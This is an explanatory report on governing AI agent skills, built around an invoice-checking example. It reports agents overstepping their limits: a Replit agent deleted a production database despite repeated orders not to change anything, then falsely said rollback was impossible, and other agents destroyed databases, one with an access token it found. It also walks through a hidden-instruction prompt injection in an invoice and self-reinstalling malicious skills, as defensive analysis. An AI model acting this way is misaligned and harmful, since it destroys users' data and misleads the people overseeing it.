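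The location also determines whom the chain protects against. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs the add-only log itself. It proposes putting hashes on a blockchain, but accepts that a trusted timestamping service could do a similar job. For invoice-check, storage that another department controls is probably enough to protect against a dishonest accountant. An outside auditor might reasonably want a copy of the hash too.

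A hash chain can't show whether the harness failed to write an entry or wrote a false one. Dai and colleagues made a harness with a hash-chained log omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but comparison with the outside log exposed the error in every one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Buyers who are promised "tamper-proof logs" should therefore ask which other log the supplier compares them with.

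### Volume, secrets and retention

Detailed logs grow quickly. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, one attack on an agent produced 521 system events, which their software merged into 37. A team of six agents produced 3,153 events even after merging. The outside log that Dai and colleagues kept was 2.78 times the size of the records it was used to check, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers saved each version. They calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough. A company can keep every ledger change and approval, and delete records of routine file openings after a few weeks.

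Sensitive content is a harder problem. A log containing the full text of every invoice would become a second store of bank details, open to everyone who investigates errors. If a script printed its login token, the log could contain that too. The harness should remove secrets before it writes an entry. The record for invoice-check needs only the invoice number, since the invoice is already in the finance folder.

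Some investigations do need the full inputs, but a hash chain makes it awkward to delete them later. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the inputs and calculates each entry's hash from a fingerprint of them. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted text but keeps the fingerprint, so the chain still passes its check. Someone could discover a salary by computing the fingerprint of every plausible amount and looking for a match, but mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this. The remaining entries also contain user names, which are personal data.

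Retention periods can therefore differ by field. The finance department might delete full inputs after three months but keep the approvals and ledger changes for as long as it keeps its accounts. An auditor who asked two years later about November's correction could still get an answer. If a law sets a minimum period for some logs, they have to be kept at least that long.

### Alerts worth setting

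Few people will read these logs unless something sends them there, and careful reading catches less than one might expect. When Dai and colleagues showed altered records to human readers in groups of three, the majority noticed 37% of the alterations. One language model noticed 49%, and another noticed 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. A program that compares logs and raises an alarm is more reliable. For invoice-check, three alerts would be a good start:

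- The ledger server records a change under the agent's login that has no matching entry in the harness's log, or no approval where one is necessary.
- The script tries to contact any address other than the ledger server. The proxy blocks the attempt, but an approved script has no reason to make one.
- The log has a gap, such as a run that starts and never ends, a missing entry number or a hash that doesn't match.

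All three should be rare in normal work, so somebody can investigate each one. An alert for every file the script opened would go off hundreds of times a month, and staff would soon ignore it.

### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article prescribes fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention hash chains or a second log.

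Providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, must keep the logs, and so must deployers, which use it in their work. According to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, providers must keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers. Providers must also explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*.

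None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set these dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The first date was originally 2 August 2026. A system already in use before its date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

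Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what the company uses it for. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III. Comparing supplier invoices with a ledger isn't like any of these, so invoice-check probably falls outside the logging duty. A skill that ranked job applicants would probably fall under it, even if it ran in the same harness. Companies that have to comply don't yet have a finished technical standard to consult. At the end of September 2026, Zhao found the international standard on AI logging still in final draft and its European counterpart awaiting approval.

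## What can be undone after a script has run?

Suppose invoice-check 2.4.0 passes review with a flaw that makes it misread some amounts, and it posts 400 wrong corrections before anyone notices. The company can return to version 2.3.0 in minutes, and the next run will be correct. The 400 entries will still be wrong, because replacing the skill's files doesn't change the ledger. People use "rollback" for both restoring the old version and repairing the entries, so a manager who hears that the team has "rolled back" should ask which one they mean.

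According to the documentation for Replit, a service where people build apps with an AI agent, rolling back an app's code doesn't change its production data (the live data its customers use), and restoring that data doesn't change the code. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), researchers made and then reversed changes to an agent itself, such as edits to its system prompt. The restored agent performed like the original to within one task in 20, but restoring it didn't undo the answers it had already given or the tool calls it had already made.

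### Recalling a bad version

If the flaw is an honest mistake, the technical owner should first check that going back to 2.3.0 doesn't bring back a security flaw that 2.4.0 fixed. The registry's administrator then blocks 2.4.0 and approves 2.3.0 again, after which the loader rejects any folder with the 2.4.0 hash.

A malicious version needs a fuller recall:

1. Block the version in the registry, so that nobody else can install or load it.
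2. Find every installed copy on laptops, servers and in code repositories.
3. End every running session that has loaded the skill, since its instructions stay in the session's context even after someone deletes the folder.
4. Revoke every credential the skill could have read, and issue new ones.
5. Remove anything the skill added to the agent's memory, standing instructions or settings.

The team should end sessions and revoke credentials before it finishes the search, because a thief can use a stolen login in the meantime. It should also save the logs and a copy of the skill before it cleans a machine. eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* advises companies to rehearse these steps, including the forensic review.

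Delisting a skill from a marketplace stops new installations, but Li and colleagues point out that no mechanism extends the withdrawal to copies already installed. Users therefore have to find and remove those copies themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how, in August 2026, Vercel and GitHub removed malicious skills within 12 hours of a report. Copies may still remain in other repositories, in directories that had collected them and on users' machines, so Zenity Labs told companies to look for the skills by name and to search their network logs for requests to the attackers' server.

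Blocking a malicious skill by name may not be enough. After ClawHub removed one named "clawhub" in February, Snyk found a variant named "clawdhub1" that already had nearly 100 installations.

Companies are most likely to forget to undo the changes a skill made outside its own folder, because deleting the folder seems to finish the job. *MalSkillBench* includes a skill, project-init, that attached itself to the start of the agent's sessions, so after a single use, every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if nobody used the skill again. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes another skill that told the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. A skill can also edit files such as AGENTS.md, which the agent reads in every session.

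It is usually safer to rebuild the agent's settings and memory from a clean copy, which must predate the skill, than to hunt for each change. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a saved agent state can be technically sound and still contain a document that failed its checks or an outdated plan. The most recent saved state is therefore not always the right one to restore.

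### Which effects can be reversed

What the script did to data and systems is a separate problem, and the answer depends on the action:

| Kind of effect | Example | What the company can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The script overwrites September's report, and a snapshot exists | The old report comes back exactly |
| Compensable | The script posts a wrong ledger entry | A counter-entry corrects the balance, and both entries stay in the books |
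| Irreversible | The script sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger | The company can warn the supplier, but the stranger still has the details |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a finer scale with five classes. It adds one for actions that change nothing and one for actions that are hard to recover from, such as those that need an outside process or unlimited effort. It also sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action must already have the right to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

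Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. They classified 333 as having no effect and 115 of the other 203, more than half, as irreversible. These are draft ratings made with AI help. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, also with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher (harder to undo) and 6 were lower. The exact share of irreversible tools is therefore uncertain, but the review gives no reason to think the draft overstated it.

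An action's reversibility can also depend on circumstances that a tool's name doesn't reveal. In one of their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Their classifier treats an unknown action as irreversible, and a company would be wise to do the same when deciding which actions need advance approval.

### Methods of undoing, and their limits

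A snapshot is a saved copy of a file, folder or disk at one moment. Restoring it also removes every change made since then. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases, though a check that only compared the result with the original file would have passed. A second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it after the agent did, so it left the file unchanged in all eight cases for a person to handle. A third method merged the versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person in the four where both edits changed the same line.

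Databases have a more precise tool, the transaction, which groups several changes so that the database applies either all of them or none. If invoice-check fails after 200 of 400 corrections and hasn't yet committed the transaction (made it final), the command ROLLBACK removes all 200. After the commit, ROLLBACK does nothing. In Waghmare and Sufi's test, the database tool committed each change before returning control to the agent, so the later ROLLBACK had nothing to cancel. A transaction would not have helped with the 400 misread amounts, because the script finished without an error.

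Point-in-time recovery returns a whole database to any chosen second. Replit keeps seven days of history by default and at most 28, so it can't reverse an error found five weeks later. A restore also replaces all the live data, and afterwards the user can go further back but not forward again. Replit therefore offers a read-only view of the old data. If a few hundred entries are wrong, looking up the old amounts there and changing only those entries makes more sense than a full restore.

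Staged writes avoid the problem by holding a change until a person or program has checked it. *Cordon* (2026) proposes this for an agent's whole task. The system records local changes so it can reverse them, holds back actions that would affect the outside world, and releases those actions only after checking the task's result as a whole. If the ledger held payments until the evening, a mistake found in the afternoon would cost nobody any money. But holding an action doesn't help if the check misses the error, and some actions can't wait because the agent needs their real results to continue.

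A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund. By the time it happens, other people may have seen the error and relied on it. It can also fail or cost money, as when a hotel charges a cancellation fee. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. The paper identifies rollback as the part of its design that current systems are furthest from supporting.

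### Research on agents that can undo

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long job divided into steps that each have a compensating step. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *GoEX* (2024) proposed that people check a language model's action after the model has carried it out and reverse it if it is wrong. Where reversal might not work, the system would limit the possible damage beforehand.

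Later researchers have concentrated on effects that cannot be reversed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It lets reversible actions go ahead, with a compensating action ready. It queues irreversible ones, such as emails, and tells the agent so. It releases the queued actions when the whole task is complete and no earlier work on the same data is pending, or discards them if the task fails.

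They tested this on emails that should never go out because the task behind them had failed or become invalid. Each method had 500 attempts:

| Method | Invalid emails that went out |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

All the methods delivered every valid email. Two older techniques also blocked every invalid email once they had special code for the email tool, so the main finding is that an irreversible action has to wait. The last row matters most to a company considering such a system, because a wrong label removed most of the protection.

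For ordinary failures, Atomix did about as well as restoring a saved state. In a simulated online shop where each tool call had a 30% chance of an injected fault, agents completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%) with Atomix and 16 (53%) with the saved state. With most other methods, they completed between 0% and 7%. Faults were far more frequent than in normal use, and the agents used GPT-4.1, an old model, so these percentages don't predict how well a company's agents would do.

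Atomix is still a prototype that runs on one machine and can't control actions that bypass it. It also can't guarantee that, in a group of irreversible actions, either all happen or none do. If it released 30 supplier payments and the bank's system failed after the twelfth, twelve suppliers would have their money and the program could only report which ones.

Restoring the agent can cause new errors too. An agent that returns to a saved state from before it paid a supplier may have no record of the payment and pay again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested five systems for saving and restoring agents in 1,735 runs and found that recovery failures were common. The harness should therefore check outside records, such as the bank's list of payments, before a restored agent continues.

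### Undoing 400 wrong corrections

Suppose the finance department discovers the misread amounts a day after the run. By then, 30 of the wrong entries have triggered payments. Accountants have also made 45 valid edits to the ledger, 10 of them to unpaid entries that the script had changed.

The team's first job is to stop more damage. It blocks version 2.4.0, revokes the login that can post corrections, and holds payments for the other 370 entries.

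Restoring the ledger to the minute before the run takes a single command, but it would erase the 45 valid edits and the ledger's record of the 30 payments. The money would still be gone, and without that record the payment system might pay those suppliers a second time.

With the log's change list, a program can instead reverse the corrections one at a time:

```text
for each of the 370 unpaid entries:
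    if the amount is still the one the script wrote:
        post a counter-entry for the difference
    otherwise:
        put the entry on a list for an accountant
```

This corrects 360 entries and leaves 10 for a person. When Waghmare and Sufi tested the same kind of condition on a small database, it restored a row's old value only if nobody had changed the row since. Running the program again is also harmless, because the entries it has already corrected no longer contain the script's amount. The ledger server should carry out the check and the counter-entry in one transaction, or an accountant could edit the entry between the two.

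A person has to decide how to correct each of the 10 edited entries, because the right correction depends on the later edit. Suppose the script changed an entry from €1,980 to €1,890, and an accountant then took off a €50 discount, leaving €1,840. Restoring €1,980 would erase the discount, whereas adding the missing €90 gives the correct €1,930. But if the accountant had instead noticed the mistake and restored €1,980, adding €90 would make the entry wrong again.

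The 30 payments need counter-entries too, but those only correct the books. The company can send the rest of the money to suppliers it underpaid, but it has to ask those it overpaid to return the excess or deduct it from the next invoice, and a supplier in financial trouble may not cooperate. The company also can't unsend payment notices that suppliers have received, so it has to send corrections.

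The reversal program is itself a hastily written script with permission to change the ledger. The team should first run it on a copy of the ledger and have the head of accounts payable approve the resulting list.

### When agents deleted production data

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software companies. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent had been told eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. Development and production shared one database, so commands the agent ran while working on the app affected the live data.

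The agent then told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Neon, whose database technology Replit used, had explained that Replit's checkpoints saved an app's code and data together, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation also described this. Someone who trusted the agent could have given up on data that was still there.

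Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. As a side effect, returning to a checkpoint now restores only the development database, so recovering production data requires point-in-time recovery or a backup.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes a loss on 26 February 2026. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a list of the ones it manages. The list was on an old laptop, so when Grigorev ran Terraform on a new one, it began to build duplicates of systems that already existed. Grigorev asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates and copied the old files over. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current list with one that included the real systems, and then used Terraform to destroy everything on that list.

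This deleted a course platform with two and a half years of students' work, along with all the automatic snapshots that Grigorev could see. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that was invisible to customers and restored it after 24 hours. One table in it had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had to buy a more expensive support plan to get a quick answer.

On 24 April, a Cursor agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a customer of the cloud company Railway (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*). According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found, on the user's machine, an access token for everything in the customer's account. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a database deletion, but the agent used Railway's API, which deleted the database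 immediately. The customer could no longer see its backups either. Railway recovered the data from separate off-site disaster backups and now delays all such deletions by 48 hours.

Other Railway customers had less luck. One lost a database through the same interface on 13 April, and an employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Another customer deleted tables inside a database that still existed. Staff replied in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that this was a very different case, because Railway's safeguards covered deletion of the storage itself.

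Recovery doesn't always succeed. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July an agent mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a show that lost a finished season in October and then could not air.

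### Backups, drills and review

Grigorev and PocketOS got their data back because their providers held copies that neither the customer nor the agent could delete. Neither customer had planned for this. A company should arrange such a copy itself, in a separate account whose login is never stored on a machine that an agent uses. The storage should also refuse to delete or overwrite a backup before a set date, in case someone steals that login.

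A backup also has to last long enough. If the accountants review the ledger only at the end of each quarter and backups expire after 28 days, every remaining backup may contain a script's error by the time anyone finds it. The finance department could keep daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year.

The only way to know whether a backup works is to restore it. Grigorev now has a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night, checks that it can count the rows in one table, and keeps the copy ready as a replacement. This is a good test of whether the backup opens, but it wouldn't detect wrong amounts.

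In a quarterly drill, the team could restore the ledger from the previous night's backup to a separate server, then compare the number of entries and their total with figures saved with the backup. The team could then practise reversing ten corrections on that copy. It should record how long the restoration took and how many hours of work were missing, so that the head of accounts payable can estimate the delay and lost work a real loss would cause. The team should follow written instructions because an agent may be wrong about what is recoverable, as Lemkin found.

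After a real incident, the review should rebuild the sequence of events from the logs and give each fix an owner and a date. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands and now reads every plan before running it. For invoice-check, the technical owner would add the misread invoices to the test set, so no later version can pass with the same flaw. The reviewers should also ask why nobody stopped a run with 400 corrections when a normal month has about 60. A rule that held any run with more than 100 corrections would have given someone a reason to check it before the first payment went out.

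## How do the controls fit together, and which should come first?

Most of the controls have gaps that another control can cover. The table shows the main effect of each one, when it works, on the four sources of harm:

| Control | Careless author | Agent misuses a sound script | Hidden instruction in data | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry with human review | Prevents | – | – | Prevents |
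| Version control and pinning | Prevents | – | – | Prevents |
| Least privilege | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Scanning | Detects | – | – | Detects |
| Sandbox | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Runtime policy and approval | Limits | Prevents | Prevents | Limits |
| Structured logs | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Rollback | Repairs | Repairs | Repairs | Repairs in part, since stolen data stays stolen |

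The gaps are in the two middle columns, where nothing is wrong with the skill itself, so a company that only vets skills has no protection there.

Test requests can fill part of the gap. Anthropic advises companies to require each skill's author to submit three to five, including some that should not trigger the skill. For invoice-check, "check October's invoices" should trigger it and "remind this customer to pay" should not. The author should repeat the tests with the company's other skills installed, because a skill with a very broad description can be triggered by requests meant for another.

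### One bad invoice

Suppose a supplier sends an October invoice that is €480 too high. The invoice also contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, telling AI agents to finish by running invoice-check with the posting option. The accountant asks the agent only for a report. The script copies the invoice's text into the report, the model reads the instruction there, and the agent follows it. If the run succeeds, the script will raise the ledger entry to match the invoice, and the supplier will get €480 too much.

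The attacker never changed the skill, so the registry correctly lists it as approved, its content hash matches, and its clean scan result is still accurate.

Least privilege should end the attack. The harness gave this task a read-only login before the agent opened any invoice, so the ledger server rejects the correction. But suppose the company had instead given the agent one login for both reading and posting. The sandbox lets the request through because the script is allowed to contact the ledger server. The runtime rules hold the run until the accountant approves it. An accountant who wanted only a report ought to find this odd. But if the accountant approves it anyway, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did with a clearly dangerous command, the head of accounts payable never sees the correction because it is below €500.

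The log now has a request for a report and, under the same trace identifier, a run with posting switched on. A program can compare the two and raise an alert the same day. The logged content hash shows that the approved script ran, so the team knows to examine the invoices instead of recalling the skill. Returning to an earlier version wouldn't fix the problem. The team can use the old amount in the log's change list to make a counter-entry, and if the payment hasn't gone out yet, the company has lost only some time.

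The read-only login, the approval and the alert all depend on a correct record of the task. If the model could relabel the report as a posting run, it would weaken all three at once. A simple solution is to have the accountant choose "report" or "post" from a menu that the agent can't operate.

### What each control needs

Several controls work only if another is already in place. A company can't recall a bad version without an inventory that shows which machines have it. A review does little good unless agents are pinned to the reviewed version. On Anthropic's API, for example, a request that doesn't name a version gets the latest one, so anyone in the workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what the company's agents run.

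A rule that the head of accounts payable must approve large corrections works only if the approver and the agent have separate identities. A log needs content hashes to identify the script that ran. The sandbox and the runtime policy both depend on a correct list of what the skill may do.

Backups don't depend on any of this, so even before a company has listed any skills, it can set up a copy of the ledger that no agent can delete.

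### How much protection layers add

Suppose three layers miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that get past all three is:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer, 20 of those get past the second, and 6 get past the third. But if the second and third layers miss every attack that the first one misses, all 100 get through, or 10% of the total. That is the maximum, because the first layer stops the other 900.

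Even a partial overlap in what the layers miss can raise the combined miss rate well above 0.6%. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attacks use a trick that defeats every layer, and the layers fail independently on the other 950. If each layer's overall miss rate stays the same, about 2 of the 950 get past all three, so 52 attacks succeed (5.2%). A fourth layer that the same trick defeats could stop at most those 2. The combined miss rate can also fall below 0.6% if each layer is good at catching what the others miss.

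In Yang's test of runtime checks, fixed rules missed 5.4% of dangerous actions and a model judge missed 2.3%. If the two failed independently, both would miss 0.12% of dangerous actions, but Yang measured 0.8%. Judging by the percentages, the 0.8% was one action out of about 130, so this is only weak evidence that the two checks tend to miss the same actions.

A weak layer adds little even if it is independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the judge missed 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed about 86%. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the misses only to about 9.5%. The combined miss rate should also leave out any layer that can't stop the attack in question. For example, a scanner that misses only 10% of malicious skills still misses every instruction hidden in an invoice.

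Layers fail together when they share a weakness. If one model runs the agent, reviews new skills and judges actions, the same misleading wording may work on it in all three roles. A company that uses only Anthropic's products is close to this position, because Claude reviews uploaded skills and Claude Code's judge is also made by Anthropic. Anthropic runs the skill review in a separate environment, but that doesn't change the reviewing model's weaknesses.

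The controls also share weaknesses that don't involve models. If one administrator account can approve skills, edit logs and delete backups, anyone who steals its password can do all three. A mistake in the permissions list carries over into the login, the sandbox and the runtime rules. If the harness fails to report an action, the policy won't be applied to it and the harness's log won't record it.

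### What official and community bodies ask for

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend a trusted registry of agents, regular checks of the registry against what is running, and an allow list of approved tools and versions. They also recommend overlapping layers of security, logging by default, human approval for high-impact actions, and a way to return to a known-good version. These recommendations are close to Nguyen's set of controls. The agencies add that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

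One suggestion is to have several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes, and three copies of the same model probably won't.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out invoice-check's posting option and probably the report too, since invoices contain bank details. The agencies also advise companies to consider other solutions for repetitive work. The monthly report is a good candidate because an ordinary scheduler could run the script without a model that might follow the hidden instruction. The accountant would lose the convenience of asking for the report in conversation, but that may be acceptable.

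OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) rates malicious skills and compromised supply chains as critical risks. It rates excessive privileges, misleading metadata, unsafe file loading and weak isolation as high, and unnoticed updates, poor scanning, missing governance and reuse across platforms as medium. OWASP concludes that no single control is sufficient.

OWASP's ranking is a poor guide to the order of work. Missing governance ranks only ninth, but its main remedies include an inventory, which a company needs in order to recall malicious skills, the top-ranked risk. Anyone who cites the list should also give its date, because OWASP labelled it version 1.0 on the project's page in March, but the June edition is version 0.5.

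A company that wants to govern AI agents now has no NIST control overlay to follow, though NIST is working on them. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to a particular technology by selecting controls, changing them and adding guidance. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. As of 20 October 2026, the only documents on the page were a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI (systems that make forecasts or classifications). NIST had hoped to publish a first full draft early in the fiscal year that ended in September.

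None of these documents is binding. The agencies and OWASP only make recommendations, and NIST states that its overlays are optional. Binding duties come from other sources, such as the EU AI Act's logging rules once they apply. Banks in the EU must already follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers IT risk in general. A customer can also make a voluntary framework binding by writing it into a contract.

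### An order of adoption

The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and increasing an agent's access and independence in stages. This suits the dependencies between the controls, because the skills that can do the least harm also need the fewest controls. A company could use three risk tiers:

| Risk tier | Example | Controls that must work first |
|---|---|---|
| Low: no access to company files, commands or the network | Rewriting text that the user pastes in | Registry entry with an owner; clean scan; pinned hash; test requests |
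| Medium: reads confidential data, but writes only to its own output folder | invoice-check's report | All of the above, plus a reviewer who reads every file; a sandbox; a read-only login; logs that include the hash |
| High: changes records, deletes data or sends it outside the company | invoice-check's posting option | All of the above, plus a separate login for writing; limits and approvals for changes; a log outside the agent's control; a protected backup and a practised reversal |

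Anthropic's risk assessment rates any bundled script as a high concern. This rating is a good reason to read the script, but it would put the report and the posting option in the same tier. Classifying skills by the worst thing they can do separates the two.

The tiers protect a company only if skills in different tiers run with different permissions. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses and inherits all of that access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. A harmless-looking text skill could be just as dangerous in a session that can post to the ledger. Posting should therefore have its own session, with no other skills loaded.

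Most companies will already have skills running when they start adding controls. They should first make a protected backup, because even an unregistered agent can delete a ledger. They should then list the installed skills and withdraw every agent's right to change or delete important records until the high-tier controls are in place. Withdrawing a login takes minutes, while good runtime rules may take months to write and test.

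The company should also be able to reduce a skill's access. If the posting skill makes a serious mistake, the company can limit it to reports until the owners have fixed and retested it.

### A ten-person firm and a bank

At half an hour per skill, someone in a ten-person firm can read five skills in an afternoon. A bank with 500 skills would need 250 hours, or more than six weeks of one person's time, plus time to read every update. The bank needs a scanner to prioritize what people read, but the firm can manage without one.

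The firm's registry can be a table, and one employee can review what another writes. The firm should probably leave posting to its accountant, because correcting a few ledger entries by hand each month takes less time than building the high-tier controls. The agent then needs only a read-only login.

Small firms also get fewer controls from their suppliers. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic scans skills and plugins for malicious content only on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms this, listing only Enterprise plans. Its *Release notes* record the Enterprise launch on 6 August 2026 and no extension to the cheaper Team plan by 12 November.

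A standard Team seat costs $20 to $25 a month in the United States, and Anthropic sells the plan to groups of 2 to 150. The Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, or 50 if bought through sales, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. To get the scan, a ten-person firm would have to pay for ten empty seats, plus a separate charge for all usage. It can instead run a free scanner such as SkillSpector. Audit logs are also an Enterprise feature, so the firm has to rely on the change history in its accounting software.

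Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes a setting that requires an owner, who can see every file, to approve each skill before it enters the organisation's library. Team plans usually start with this setting off, but customers can turn it on, so Novaknown is not quite right when it also claims that turning off skill creation is the only control they can enforce.

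The review still leaves gaps. Employees can use skills they upload for themselves, and Anthropic shows administrators the names of these skills but not their files. Employees can also share them directly with colleagues unless an owner turns that off, and owners' submissions skip the review. For ten people, it is simpler to turn off skill creation, as Novaknown advises, and have one owner upload each skill after somebody else has read it.

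Even with an Enterprise plan, the bank may need its own scanner. Anthropic's scan isn't available to organisations that manage their own encryption keys or have a zero-data-retention arrangement, and a cautious bank may well do one or both. The scan also leaves out skills that were already installed and skills uploaded through the API.

The scan can replace human review. If an Enterprise customer has the scan switched on and hasn't chosen a publishing setting, skills that pass usually go into the library without an owner's approval. Customers without the scan usually get human review by default. Anthropic acknowledges that the scan won't catch a skill that misbehaves without being malicious, so the bank should switch human review back on.

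### The risk of paperwork

The objection that such frameworks turn into paperwork is partly right. The six agencies make more than 100 recommendations without ranking them, and a company could address most of them by writing a document without changing its practices.

Even a technical control can become a formality. OWASP's example code for verifying a skill's signature reads a single file. A company that ran it only on SKILL.md could truthfully report that it verifies signatures, even though nothing would check the script.

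There is also little evidence on how well a full set of controls works. The agencies give no measurements for their recommendations, and they concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. Gore did test a sandbox, a scanner and a hook together, but the tests don't show whether a company using all three would suffer less harm.

A company can gather some evidence of its own by testing its controls. For invoice-check, the team could try four things:

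- Change one line of the script on a laptop and see whether the agent refuses to load the skill.
- Hide an instruction in a test invoice, ask for a report, and see whether a test copy of the ledger server rejects the posting.
- Find every copy of version 2.3.0 and record how long the search takes.
- Reverse ten corrections on a copy of the ledger.

These tests also help the company decide which paperwork to keep. The list of installed copies makes the search faster, and the change list makes the reversal possible. If a form doesn't help anyone pass a test, make a decision or meet a legal duty, the company can probably drop it.
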